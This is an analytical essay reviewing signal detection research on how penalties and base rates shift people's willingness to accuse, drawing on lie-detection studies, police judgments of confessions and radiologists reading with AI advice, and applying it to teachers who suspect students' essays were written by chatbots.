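In the third experiment, 91 students did one ordinary patrol and one with no evidence to use, because in the story an equipment failure had kept them from seeing the suspicious people beforehand. The instructions explained that clothing, skin color, posture and expression would not help. Students still made critical errors, at rates of at least 24% for false alarms and 32% for misses. Some told the experimenters afterwards that they had judged by appearance because they had "nothing else to go on".

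A minority followed the rule. Sixteen students reduced at least one kind of critical error to the minimum in the patrol without evidence, while only two students did so in the ordinary patrol. Thirteen of the sixteen had done the ordinary patrol first, so the contrast may have helped them see that they now had no evidence to judge by.

These students could barely tell the two groups apart, yet they accused about a third of the innocent. If people judge chatbot prose in the same way, those who are worst at recognizing it will still make accusations when false ones are penalized.

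### Why people stop short

One explanation is that moving the cut-off further brings little benefit. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards, in *Costs and Payoffs In Perceptual Research*, argued that payoff curves tend to be flat near their peak, so a person can be far from the best cut-off and lose little. For example, suppose a teacher with a d′ of 1 reads 100 AI essays and 100 human ones, and a miss does one unit of harm while a false alarm does three. A neutral cut-off causes 123 units of harm, and the best cut-off, at 1.10, causes 89. Stopping halfway causes 96, which gives about four-fifths of the benefit. Someone learning by trial and error would have trouble noticing the remaining 7 units.

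The curve of harm against cut-off is steeper for a more skilled judge. Setting the cut-off 0.3 away from the best one adds about 2 units of harm if the judge's d′ is 1 and almost 4 if it is 2.2. People should therefore set their cut-offs closer to the best one in tasks with steeper curves, and Bohil and Maddox found that they do.

Ackermann and Landy (2015), in *Suboptimal decision criteria are predicted by subjectively weighted probabilities and rewards*, refined this idea. They first had people choose between lotteries, to measure how each person valued money and probabilities, and then gave them a visual detection task with unequal rewards and likelihoods. The lottery choices did not predict people's cut-offs in the way they should have if people were simply maximizing their own distorted version of the payoffs. The best predictor was how steeply a person's subjective gain rose as they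 began to move their cut-off away from the neutral point. People seem to decide how far to move it based on how promising the first step looks. The result applies only to people whose choices fitted the lottery model, since the experimenters dropped six who used other strategies, including one who calculated the expected winnings.

Unequal rewards shift people's cut-offs less than unequal base rates do. The flat curve can't explain this difference, because a 3:1 ratio produces the same curve in either case. Bohil and Maddox, who also found the difference, explain it by a wish to be right that competes with the wish to earn. Leaning towards the more common answer raises both earnings and accuracy, but leaning towards an answer that only pays better makes a person wrong more often. With a d′ of 1 and a 3:1 payoff, the cut-off that earns the most lowers accuracy from 69% to 61%. If people care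 about both goals, they will settle on a cut-off between the most accurate one and the best-paid one.

Experimenters can test the accuracy explanation by changing the feedback people receive. They usually reveal the right answer after each trial, which draws attention to accuracy. They can instead show what someone using the cut-off that earns the most would have earned, even on trials where that person would have been wrong. This feedback has brought people closer to the best cut-off when payoffs are unequal but not when base rates are, as the accuracy explanation predicts. However, that comparison rests on only five people.

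Neither explanation fits the security patrols well. The payoff curve there was not flat, since the students earned less than half of what they could have. A wish to be accurate also doesn't explain the version in which 70% of the people were familiar. The students would have been right 70% of the time if they had always said "old", but without feedback they were right less than 60% of the time.

Kantner and colleagues conclude that people rely too heavily on whatever evidence they have, however poor, and "would rather attempt to be *correct* than be *correctly biased*." In support of this, students shifted more in the patrol without evidence, but only if they had already done the ordinary patrol. Those who started without evidence shifted by about the same amount in both. Kantner and colleagues trace the idea to Green and Swets, two founders of signal detection theory, who suspected that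 a listener would feel irresponsible giving answers they could have given with the headphones off. A teacher who passes every essay because she can't tell who wrote it may feel the same way.

A cut-off that varies from trial to trial could also make shifts look too small, but this can't explain why rewards had less effect than likelihoods, because Zheng and colleagues estimated similar variation in all their conditions. People may also overestimate their own sensitivity and so think they need to shift their cut-off less. To distinguish this from a desire to be accurate, Locke and Robinson suggest asking people how well they think they performed and how much they cared about being right compared with earning more.

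A single experiment could help distinguish these explanations by varying the quality of the evidence, the payoffs and the base rates, and by asking for probabilities as well as verdicts. People who overuse weak evidence should give probabilities that are too extreme. People who care mainly about accuracy may give well-calibrated probabilities and still choose the answer they think is more likely, whatever it pays. People who stop adjusting early because the payoff curve is flat should improve when the experimenter shows more clearly how much they lose by doing so. The remedies differ too, since telling a teacher that she recognizes chatbot prose barely better than chance addresses overuse of weak evidence but not a preference for accuracy over payoff.

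### Answering to an audience

Nobody in these experiments had to explain a verdict. In research on accountability, experimenters tell some participants that they will have to justify their judgments to someone, and compare them with others who answer in private. Lerner and Tetlock reviewed this research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and found that having to justify oneself improves judgment only under particular conditions. People think more carefully and self-critically if they learn about the audience before they make up their minds, and if they don't know what it wants to hear. It also helps if the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy, has a legitimate reason to ask, and is interested in how they reached the judgment.

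People who know their audience's opinion tend to move towards it, and people who have already committed themselves tend to look for reasons why they were right. A teacher called before an appeals panel has already made the accusation, so she is more likely to defend it more strongly than to look at the essay afresh. The conditions would be much closer to the favorable ones if she were told, before reading any essays, that a colleague would ask her to explain a random sample of her verdicts, including those on essays she passed.

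More careful thinking doesn't always help, because people may apply it to useless evidence. In *Accountability: A Social Magnifier of the Dilution Effect* (1989), Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict students' grades from relevant information, sometimes mixed with irrelevant details. The irrelevant details made people rely less on the relevant information, and the effect was stronger among those who expected to justify their predictions. The students on patrol made a similar mistake without an audience. A judge who has to defend a verdict of "AI" may therefore collect more signs of chatbot prose without checking whether any of them distinguishes chatbots from people.

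It also matters whether judges answer for getting the verdict right (outcome accountability) or for reaching it in a sensible way (process accountability). In their review, Lerner and Tetlock favor process accountability, arguing that people who answer only for results tend to become anxious and defend earlier choices. But in a later experiment, *Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty* (2017), Chang, Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability for a ten-month tournament. Those who answered for outcomes were more accurate than those who answered for process, and the gap grew with time. Process accountability did lead forecasters to share more useful knowledge with others.

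The tournament eventually revealed every outcome, but few misses come to light with disputed essays, so a teacher held accountable for outcomes answers mainly for false alarms. Under process accountability, a reviewer can ask how the teacher reached a verdict of "human" as easily as a verdict of "AI". Process accountability should therefore bias the cut-off less, even if outcome accountability is better where the truth always emerges. This is an inference, because these studies measured the quality of people's judgments, not how their cut-offs moved under unequal penalties.

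### From cents to careers

The largest penalty in the patrol experiments was 20 cents, and people in the dot experiment lost no points for wrong answers, only the chance to win some. A threat to someone's career could easily have a stronger effect. Even if people moved only a third of the way to the best cut-off, a penalty ratio of 100:1 would shift their cut-off about four times as far as a ratio of 3:1. None of these results shows that the one-third figure would hold at such extreme ratios.

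The threat of a ruinous complaint could also affect professionals less than its size suggests, because such complaints are too rare to give them practice. Laboratory participants, by contrast, face the same small loss repeatedly, and some learn of each error immediately.

Reputation may also change what people are trying to do. In the laboratory, wanting to be right competes with wanting money, so unequal payoffs bias answers less. At work, being right is part of a good reputation, so the two motives may reinforce each other unless only one kind of error comes to light. Laboratory participants also have to choose an answer on every trial, whereas a frightened teacher can put an essay aside, ask a colleague to decide or give a mediocre grade without mentioning AI. Her hit and false-alarm rates would not reflect these cases unless someone recorded that she gave no verdict.

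## Lie detection: reluctance to accuse, and readiness to suspect

Unlike people who compare clouds of dots, someone who calls a statement a lie is accusing a person, much as a teacher does by attributing an essay to a chatbot. Psychologists have run hundreds of lie-detection experiments. The signal in them is a lie, so a hit means recognizing a lie and a false alarm means calling a true statement a lie. Most people lean towards "truth", while police investigators often lean towards "guilty". Unequal penalties could explain both tendencies, but so could other factors.

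### Why people tend to believe

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying, without special training or equipment. The judges were right 54% of the time, recognizing 61% of the true statements but only 47% of the lies. The average d′ was 0.24, and the 61% and 47% rates imply a c of about 0.17, a mild reluctance to say "lie".

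People's readiness to say "lie" varied more across the experiments than their ability to tell lies from true statements. In experiments where people caught more lies, they usually also called more true statements lies.

Bond and DePaulo explain the reluctance by a double standard. People regard their own lies as practical and harmless but see other people's as a moral failing, so calling a statement a lie implies that the speaker is a liar. That is a serious charge, since college students rated being a liar lowest of 555 personality traits. The reluctance seems strongest face to face. People believed about 65% of what a conversation partner told them, but only about 55% of what a speaker told someone else. This could be politeness, but people also have less attention to spare for spotting lies when they are taking part in the conversation.

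The psychologist Timothy Levine offers an explanation that doesn't depend on a fear of accusing anyone. According to his truth-default theory, people believe what they hear without considering that it might be a lie. They become suspicious only when something prompts them to, such as a contradiction, an obvious motive to lie or a warning from a third party.

Believing people by default makes sense if lies are rare. If one statement in ten is a lie, a person who believes everything will be right 90% of the time, while a person with the average hit and false-alarm rates from Bond and DePaulo's review will be right only 60%. By that standard, people in experiments are far too suspicious, perhaps because the experimenter has just asked them to look for lies. Most experiments also use equal numbers of lies and truths, which makes a habit of believing people less accurate than it would be in daily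 life. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyzes Bond and DePaulo's data with this problem in mind.

A rival account is that people hesitate to accuse others mainly to protect their own reputation. Ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney (2016) point out that proving a lie often takes time and independent evidence, so anyone who makes an accusation on the spot risks their reputation, particularly if they're wrong. They also cite research in which indirect measures suggest that people can detect lies unconsciously, even though they do badly when asked outright. If so, people sometimes register evidence of a lie without making an accusation, but they can't be deliberately withholding a suspicion they don't know they have.

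People may hold back from accusing someone of lying because they think a lie is too unlikely, as in truth-default theory, or because their threshold for accusing is high, as in the reputational account. If they privately gave a statement a 60% chance of being a lie and still answered "truth", that would point to a high threshold.

### An accusation that costs someone £2

Von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024), in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, gave people an actual reason not to accuse others of lying. They first asked 986 people online to describe something they planned to do the following weekend, and then to describe something they didn't intend to do as if they planned to do it. Writers could earn a £2 bonus if a later reader believed the false statement. The researchers removed poor entries and picked 510 statements, half of them false.

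They then recruited 2,040 judges, who each read one statement and called it true or false. A correct verdict earned the judge £0.50. The judges knew that half of the statements were false and that an accusation would reduce the author's pay. The author lost the money whether or not the accusation was correct. An earlier version of the paper, *Lie-detection algorithms attract few users but vastly increase accusation rates* (2023), gives the amount as £2.

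Of the 510 judges who worked without help, only 19.2% accused the author of lying. They were right 46% of the time, which is not significantly different from chance.

The published percentages are enough to work out the signal detection measures. The judges made 98 accusations, 40 right and 58 wrong. With 255 lies and 255 true statements, that is a hit rate of 16% and a false-alarm rate of 23%. These rates give a d′ of −0.26, which probably reflects chance, and a c of 0.88, about five times as far from neutral as the average in Bond and DePaulo's review. Each judge gave only one verdict, so this c describes the group, and we can't tell from it whether everybody was fairly cautious or whether a minority accused freely and the rest would never have accused anyone.

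The judges' pay gave them no reason to lean either way, but when accuracy is this close to chance, even a slight social reluctance to accuse can decide the verdict. The author's loss works like k in the earlier threshold formula because it follows every accusation, right or wrong. Suppose a judge cares about the author's money a tenth as much as their own. The author's £2 loss then feels like a 20p loss to the judge, who should accuse only when at least 70% sure. A judge who cares a quarter as much should never accuse, however strong the evidence. Ordinary generosity could therefore produce a very low accusation rate.

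The judges were anonymous, so concern for their reputation had little direct effect on their reluctance to accuse. They may have brought a habit of caution from daily life, where false accusations have consequences. They may also have felt guilty at the thought of costing an honest person £2. Von Schenk and colleagues never varied the cost of an accusation, so their experiment can't separate the effects of habit, guilt and fear of blame.

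Changes to the design would help separate the reasons judges are reluctant to accuse. If the author's pay no longer depended on the verdict, judges would have no generous reason to avoid accusing, and any remaining reluctance would look more like habit or a default belief in what people say. If authors lost money only when an accusation was false, judges would have less reason to spare those they thought were lying. If authors saw the judge's name and the payments stayed the same, judges would also have their reputation to consider.

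Without such variations, the contrast with other lie-detection experiments is hard to explain. The £2 may have made the judges more reluctant to accuse, but so might the material, since a few written sentences about somebody's weekend plans give a reader little to be suspicious about.

### When an algorithm accuses first

The other 1,530 judges knew that a lie-detection algorithm existed and that it did better than people on average. Von Schenk and colleagues had trained it on the collected statements, and it was right 67% of the time. Unlike the judges, it tended to call statements lies, flagging 81% of the lies but also 47% of the true statements.

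One group of 510 judges received the algorithm's verdict automatically. A second group could buy it for 5p. A third could ask to buy it, but those who did learned that it was unavailable and got their money back. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of accusations and signal detection measures.

| | Lies called lies (of 255) | True statements called lies (of 255) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
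| No algorithm | 40 | 58 | −0.26 | +0.88 |
| Advice requested but withheld | 55 | 63 | −0.10 | +0.74 |
| Advice given to everyone | 94 | 61 | 0.37 | +0.52 |
| Advice on sale | 83 | 79 | 0.04 | +0.47 |
| Algorithm alone | 206 | 120 | 0.94 | −0.40 |

Giving every judge the algorithm's advice more than doubled correct accusations and barely changed false ones. Selling the advice also doubled correct accusations, but false ones rose by about a third. Only 31% of judges bought the advice when they could, and the others accused people about as often as judges who had never heard of the algorithm.

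When the algorithm flagged a statement as a lie, 85% of the buyers accused the author, compared with 40% of the judges who received the same verdict without asking for it. Von Schenk and colleagues suggest that an algorithm may let people transfer responsibility for an accusation. A teacher who suspects an essay but doesn't want to rely on her own impression could use a detection program in the same way, telling a student who complains that the program flagged the essay.

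The buyers may have trusted the algorithm. Judges were more likely to ask for advice if they thought the algorithm was better than the average person, better than they were, or unlikely to make false accusations. How guilty they expected to feel about a false accusation made no detectable difference. However, the judges answered these questions after learning whether their verdict was right, so some buyers may have rated the algorithm highly because its advice had just earned them 50p.

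Buyers also followed the algorithm when it classified a statement as true. Only 6% of them then accused the author, compared with 28% of buyers who had asked for advice but not received it. Trust in the algorithm easily explains this, but so could a wish to avoid responsibility, since a buyer who goes against the algorithm and makes a false accusation has nobody else to blame.

Self-selection may explain much of the gap between 85% and 40%. Suppose 31% of people are willing to use an algorithm and act like the buyers, while everyone else ignores it and accuses 20% of the time. If all of them received the advice, they would accuse 40% of the time when a statement was flagged and 15% when it was cleared, close to the observed 40% and 13%. Buying the advice therefore need not have changed how anyone responded to it. Von Schenk and colleagues make a similar argument from the overall accusation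 rate, but they also mention that paying may commit people to following the advice.

Self-selection doesn't explain why the willing users followed the algorithm. They may have trusted it, or they may have used it as cover for making an accusation. An experimenter could separate these explanations by giving some judges the algorithm's verdict and telling others only that 63% of statements with similar wording are lies, which is how often the algorithm's accusations were correct. Both groups would have equally good evidence, but only the first could point to the algorithm's accusation to justify their own.

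The judges who ignored the algorithm may have been acting rationally. Only 63% of the statements it flagged were lies, so a judge who required 70% certainty before making an accusation should still have said "truth". By the earlier calculation, accusing on this evidence is a bad choice for any judge who cares about the author's money at least about 7% as much as their own.

### Rejecting a confident accusation

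A more confident algorithm may not make people more willing to accuse. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, found that people moved further from an AI's verdict when it was more confident, especially when the verdict was "lie".

The study's 373 participants each read ten statements about events such as a car accident or an operation, along with a verdict from a fictitious AI. The verdict was given on a scale from −50 (certain lie) to +50 (certain truth), and participants answered on the same scale. Roughly half saw an AI that was right 89% of the time, and the rest saw one that was right 54% of the time. On average, participants moved the AI's verdicts of "lie" 19 points towards "truth", but moved its verdicts of "truth" only 5 points towards "lie".

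A simpler explanation fits the averages as well as a special reluctance to endorse accusations does. Suppose people's own opinions average +14, a mild lean towards "truth", and they settle halfway between their opinion and the AI's. The AI's verdicts averaged about 25 points from the middle, so people would move an accusation by roughly 20 points, from −25 to about −5, but a verdict of "truth" by only 5 or 6, from +25 to about +20. They would also make bigger changes when the AI is more confident, even if they don't distrust confidence, because its verdict starts further from their own opinion.

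Overriding the AI made people less accurate. The area under the ROC curve was 0.90 for the better AI alone and 0.76 for the people it advised. A general shift towards "truth" can't explain this loss, because it would leave the area unchanged. The participants must also have changed how the statements ranked from least to most suspicious, by mixing their own weak evidence with the AI's stronger evidence. Those who believed they were better than the AI made larger changes.

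Loconte and colleagues suggest that the social cost of accusing someone also played a part. Their experiment offers little support for this, since participants earned nothing extra for accuracy and had no reason to think an accusation would hurt the author. The experiment does suggest that a teacher may reject a positive result from a detection program because she overrates her own ability, even if she isn't afraid to make a complaint.

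### Investigators who expect guilt

Police investigators seem to have the opposite bias. In *He's Guilty!*, Meissner and Kassin (2002) had 44 investigators from Florida and Ontario and 40 students watch videos in which eight suspects, four of them guilty, denied a crime. Half of the students had been trained in interrogation techniques. The investigators were more confident than the students but no more accurate. People with more training and experience were more likely to say that a suspect was lying, and Meissner and Kassin found the same pattern when they reviewed earlier studies.

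An investigator who disbelieves a suspect's denial could be quick to see lies or quick to see guilt, because a guilty suspect's denial is a lie. Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005), in *I'd Know a False Confession if I Saw One*, separated the two tendencies by using confessions, which someone quick to see lies should reject and someone quick to see guilt should accept. They recorded prison inmates confessing to the crimes they had committed and to crimes they had not, then played ten confessions, five of them false, to 57 investigators and 61 students.

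The investigators accepted 65% of the confessions and the students accepted 55%. Both groups accepted about 63% of the true confessions (hits), but the investigators accepted 67% of the false ones (false alarms) and the students accepted 46%. A lower cut-off alone would have raised both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. The investigators therefore leaned towards guilt and were also worse at telling true confessions from false ones.

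Training is one possible cause. The investigators with special training in detecting deception made more false alarms, and so did those with longer careers. Kassin and colleagues note that police manuals recommend watching for signs such as slouching and averted eyes, which don't reliably indicate lying. But the findings on training and career length are correlations, and officers who are already suspicious may be more likely to seek the training or stay in the job.

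*Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?*, a meta-analysis of 30 studies, found that training overall made people better at recognizing lies and had almost no effect on how well they recognized true statements. Training therefore does more than make people suspicious. If it had only made them more willing to answer "lie", they would have become worse at recognizing true statements. The effect also depends on what the course teaches, since people who learned to look for signs of truthfulness improved only on true statements.

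Not all professionals share the investigators' bias. Bond and DePaulo looked at many kinds of experts, including judges, psychiatrists, auditors and police officers. The experts appeared more suspicious than other people in comparisons between separate studies, but when both groups judged the same statements, the difference was small and not statistically significant.

Investigators may instead have been using the base rate they know from work. If most people who confess to the police are guilty, an officer is right to believe most confessions, but will look biased in an experiment where half are false. Kassin and colleagues tested this by telling another 20 investigators and 21 students that half of the confessions were false, then showing them the same ten videos. These investigators accepted 51.5% of the confessions, about the same as the students.

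This is the best evidence for the base-rate explanation, but there were few officers, and a person who knows that five of ten confessions are false can keep count and balance their answers without changing how they judge any one of them. The judges in the £2 experiment couldn't do this because each read only one statement. They made very few accusations even though they also knew that half the statements were false.

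The remaining explanation is that investigators fear letting a guilty person go. If a released suspect attacks someone else, it can become a scandal within days, while a wrongful conviction may take years to come to light. In 1989, five teenagers confessed to an attack on a jogger in New York's Central Park and went to prison. Thirteen years later another man confessed, and DNA evidence supported his account. An officer may also see "he's lying" as a reason to ask more questions, which seems to do little harm to an innocent suspect. The harm is much greater if the questioning produces a false confession that a jury believes.

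None of these experiments penalized investigators for either error, so such fears could have affected their judgments only through a habit carried over from work. That habit should have persisted after the investigators learned that half the confessions were false, because learning this gave them no reason to see releasing a guilty person as less serious. Their bias toward believing confessions disappeared, which favors the base-rate explanation, unless the officers were simply balancing their "true" and "false" answers. A real penalty could still affect their judgments on the job.

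Even with the bias removed, the investigators judged confessions correctly only 48.5% of the time, no better than chance. Yet they rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, compared with 5.7 among the students.

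## Radiologists: when missing something is the feared error

Radiologists have more to fear from a miss than from a false alarm. Their false alarms usually lead to another scan, while a police investigator's can help put an innocent person in prison. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* cites Leonard Berlin's 1995 study of malpractice suits in Cook County, Illinois, most of which alleged a missed diagnosis. Most British claims against radiologists also concern a missed or late tumor diagnosis, according to *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*.

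The signal here is disease. A miss means a sick patient goes home, and a false alarm means a healthy one comes back for more tests. In medical papers, "sensitivity" means the hit rate, not d′, and "specificity" means the share of healthy patients correctly cleared.

### Fear of lawsuits and recall rates

In 2005, Joann Elmore and colleagues published a test of whether fear of lawsuits leads radiologists to recall more women after screening mammograms. According to AuntMinnie's *Breast rads believe malpractice fears prompt more recalls*, they expected more recalls from radiologists who worried more about malpractice or had already faced a claim. They surveyed 124 radiologists in three American states and compared their answers with their readings of 557,143 mammograms.

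RSNA's *Medical Malpractice Concerns Lead to More Breast Biopsies* (2005) reports that 72.4% of the radiologists surveyed said malpractice concerns had moderately or greatly increased how often they recommended further mammography or ultrasound, and 58.5% said the same about biopsies. About half had faced at least one malpractice claim. Yet neither a radiologist's level of concern nor a past claim predicted how many women that radiologist recalled for further tests.

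Elmore and her co-author Carl D'Orsi suspected that fear was too common to show up in such a comparison. If every radiologist is afraid, fear can raise all their recall rates without making the rates differ from one another. In AuntMinnie's *Part II*, an interview about the results, Elmore said that all the radiologists had chosen one of the top two points on a five-point scale of concern. But the survey results don't quite fit this account. Only 76.4% of the radiologists expressed concern about the effect of malpractice on mammography, so about a quarter were less worried on that question and could be compared with the rest.

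If American radiologists fear missing a cancer more than radiologists elsewhere do, they should recall more patients for further tests. *Radiologists' Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography* (Mohd Norsuddin, Mello-Thoms and colleagues, 2019) cites recall rates after a first mammogram that have ranged from 1.4% in the Netherlands to 15% in the United States. This difference fits the prediction, but countries also differ in how they train radiologists and organize screening.

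Alternatively, other differences between radiologists may hide a small effect of fear. AuntMinnie's *Radiologist factors influence mammography recall rates* describes a study by Giess and colleagues of 61,198 examinations, in which radiologists with more than 20 years of experience were 57% less likely to recall a woman than those with under ten years. Malpractice concerns again had no association with recall, but the study's 13 radiologists were too few to rule out a modest effect. *Radiologist uncertainty and the interpretation of screening* (2004) reports that, among 139 radiologists, those more troubled by uncertainty did not perform significantly differently.

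Radiologists may also be wrong about why they recall so many women. Those in Elmore's survey thought that malpractice concerns influenced their peers more than themselves. A radiologist could also blame lawyers for a low threshold that she would have chosen anyway because a miss can kill someone. Three or four in every 1,000 women screened in North America have breast cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. Suppose a radiologist recalls 100 of those 1,000 women and finds three cancers. Then 3% of the recalled women have cancer, and the probability is even lower for those with the least suspicious mammograms. By the threshold formula, recalling a woman at a 3% probability of cancer means treating a miss as about 32 times as bad as a false alarm. Many patients would agree with that ratio. Fear of a lawsuit and concern for the patient both lower the threshold,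 so a low threshold is weak evidence that a radiologist fears being sued.

Radiologists' fear of being sued is out of proportion to the risk. According to DOTmed's *Radiologists Overestimate Their Overall Risk of Malpractice Lawsuits in Breast Imaging*, radiologists surveyed in 2002 put their chance of being sued over the next five years at 41%, but only 8% had reported a claim in the previous five. In 2006 the figures were 35% and 10%. If radiologists' beliefs about risk depend so little on the actual risk, changing the law may do little to change their behavior.

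Evidence from emergency medicine fits this idea. Texas in 2003, and Georgia and South Carolina in 2005, made it much harder to sue emergency doctors successfully, but ACEP Now (2015) reports that researchers found no resulting change in how the doctors practiced. NBER's *Malpractice Allegations Alter Practice Patterns of Emergency Department Doctors* reports that emergency doctors treat patients more intensively after being accused of malpractice. The researchers could not tell whether the extra treatment helped patients, so they did not call it defensive. If both results hold for radiologists, an accusation may affect their decisions more than the odds of losing a lawsuit. Elmore's null result for past claims is a reason for doubt, although she compared different radiologists rather than the same radiologist's decisions before and after a claim.

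### Rare cancers and expected cancers

Radiologists' cut-offs also depend on how often they expect to see disease. In an artificial baggage-screening task, people's miss rate was four times as high when 1% of bags contained a target as when 50% did, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) attribute it mainly to a shift in the cut-off, with little change in people's ability to tell targets from non-targets. People also stop searching sooner when they expect to find nothing.

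Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, looked for the effect in a working hospital. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists, under fictitious names. This raised the share of mammograms showing cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing the added cases. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory, where half the cases showed cancer.

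The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the hospital and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers that the hospital readings had missed. The false alarm rate was higher in the laboratory (27%) than in the hospital (20%), but the difference was not statistically significant.

These rates imply a c of 0.16 in the hospital and −0.28 in the laboratory, so the radiologists were more reluctant to report cancer when it was rare. The implied d′ was also lower in the hospital (1.37) than in the laboratory (1.79), so some of the extra misses may have come from working conditions rather than caution. Evans and colleagues couldn't separate the two, because no hospital finds cancer in half its screening mammograms, and a laboratory study with a realistic share of cancers would need thousands of normal images.

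Nobody can sue over a laboratory reading, so fear of lawsuits should have made the radiologists readier to report cancer in the hospital than in the laboratory. But they reported fewer of the real cancers in the hospital and, if anything, raised fewer false alarms. The rarity of cancer and the other differences between the two settings outweighed any effect that fear had on their cut-offs.

In mammography, the rarity of cancer makes radiologists less likely to report it, while the fear of missing it makes them more likely to. For a teacher who rarely sees chatbot essays and is afraid of making a false accusation, both rarity and fear make it more likely that the teacher will judge an essay to be human-written.

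*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that rewarding people for finding a rare target reduces the low-prevalence effect. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, experts and novices looking for a type of immature blood cell adjusted their criterion to its frequency only when they were told whether their answers were right. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammogram task by Kunar and colleagues in which cancers were rare but the feedback exaggerated how many the participants had missed. The participants became too ready to report cancer, the reverse of the usual effect.

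Radiologists also get uneven feedback at work. A follow-up scan soon reveals a false alarm, but a miss may not be found until the cancer has grown. News of a colleague's lawsuit is feedback only about misses. It could lower a radiologist's cut-off for recalling patients by making the consequences of a miss seem more serious, or by making missed cancers seem more common than they are. Recall rates alone don't show which explanation is right.

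Expectations about a particular patient can have a similar effect. In *Increasing Prevalence Expectation in Thoracic Radiology Leads to Overcall* (Littlefair and Mello-Thoms, 2016), 33 radiologists searched 47 chest X-rays, ten of which showed a nodule. Each radiologist read the set twice, with different information about the patients each time: that they had previously had cancer, that they were applying for a visa, or nothing at all. Radiologists raised more false alarms when told the patients had previously had cancer than when told they were visa applicants. No other difference was significant.

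The obvious explanation is that radiologists expected more disease in the cancer patients. But missing a tumor in someone who has already had cancer might also seem harder to excuse, so the story about the patient could have changed both the expected base rate and the penalty for a miss. To isolate the penalty, an experimenter has to keep the images and patient information the same and change only what could happen to the radiologist.

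### When the AI's verdict stays on file

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, came close to doing this. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, at least a month apart, and decided each time whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the X-rays showed lung cancer. In the first session the radiologists worked alone. In the other three they saw the label "Normal" or "Abnormal" in the corner of each image and believed it came from an AI program.

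There was no AI program. Atalay had chosen the verdicts, which were the same in every session and wrong for 12 images, with eight healthy patients marked "Abnormal" and four cancer patients marked "Normal". In one session, the experimenter told the radiologists that the AI's results would not be saved. In the other two, they believed the results would be saved, and in one of those two, a box on the image also marked the area the AI had supposedly flagged.

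Bernstein and colleagues excluded one radiologist who doubted the cover story and did not notice the difference between keeping and deleting. The table gives the error rates of the other five on the 12 images where the AI was wrong.

| | False positives (8 healthy patients) | False negatives (4 cancer patients) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 51.4% | 2.7% |
| AI result deleted | 80.5% | 26.7% |
| AI result kept | 86.0% | 33.0% |
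| AI result kept, with box | 80.5% | 20.7% |

The AI's wrong verdicts accounted for most of the increase in errors. Even when the radiologists thought nobody would keep the AI's result, their false negatives rose about tenfold when it was wrong. They had reason to trust the program, since they had been told it was quite accurate and its verdicts were correct for the other 78 images. When the AI was right, they did better with it than without it.

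When the AI's result was kept rather than deleted, false positives were 5.5 percentage points higher (p = 0.03). False negatives were 6.3 points higher, but that difference was not significant (p = 0.13). Bernstein and colleagues suggest that radiologists are less willing to disagree with an AI when the disagreement will be on record, because agreeing seems safer if the case goes to court.

Unlike a penalty for misses or for false alarms, a penalty for disagreeing with the AI gives the radiologist two cut-offs, a lower one when the AI reports an abnormality and a higher one when it does not. Errors therefore move towards the AI's answer in both cases, as they did here. The overall recall rate alone could hide this effect, because the extra recalls and the extra misses partly cancel out.

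The evidence for the effect of the record is weak, however. Five radiologists reading eight images make 40 decisions, so 5.5 points is about two decisions. On the four cancers, the difference is about one of the 20 decisions. The radiologists may also have inferred that a program whose results go into a patient's file must be good, which would have made them trust it more whether or not they feared contradicting it.

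No one's career was at risk either. Bernstein and colleagues consider this the main limitation and think the effect may be larger in real practice. The radiologists had some reputation at stake, since they believed two of the researchers, one of them a vice chair of research, would compare their performance. But they believed this in every session, so it can't explain the difference between keeping and deleting.

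Radiologists had fewer false negatives when the kept result came with a box than when it didn't (p = 0.04). Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the box saved them effort on suspicious images and left them more attention for the rest. The session with the box always came last, though, so practice might have contributed.

*Radiologist burnout* mentions that some hospitals store permanent records of the AI's findings with the images. In 2005, when radiologists used an earlier kind of software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms, D'Orsi warned that lawyers could demand such records and question a radiologist about marks she had been right to ignore. Radiologists could protect themselves by following up every mark, which he expected to increase recalls dramatically.

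### What jurors and patients punish

Whether it is dangerous to contradict an AI depends on how other people react. Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues examined this in 2025 by asking 1,334 people to act as jurors. Each read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer and was now being sued, and decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care to the patient. The versions differed in what the AI had found and in whether jurors learned its error rate. These are the shares who sided with the patient, from AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

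| What jurors read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, and 1% of its "normal" results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but 50% of its "abnormal" results are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

In the brain-bleed case, the share of jurors who sided against the radiologist was 17 percentage points higher when the radiologist had contradicted a correct AI than when the radiologist had worked without AI. When the AI had made the same mistake as the radiologist, jurors were not significantly less likely to side against the radiologist than when no AI was used. If radiologists' losses from a miss rose in proportion to the share of jurors siding against them, a radiologist who normally followed up at a 10% probability of disease should follow up at about 8% once the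 AI had flagged the scan.

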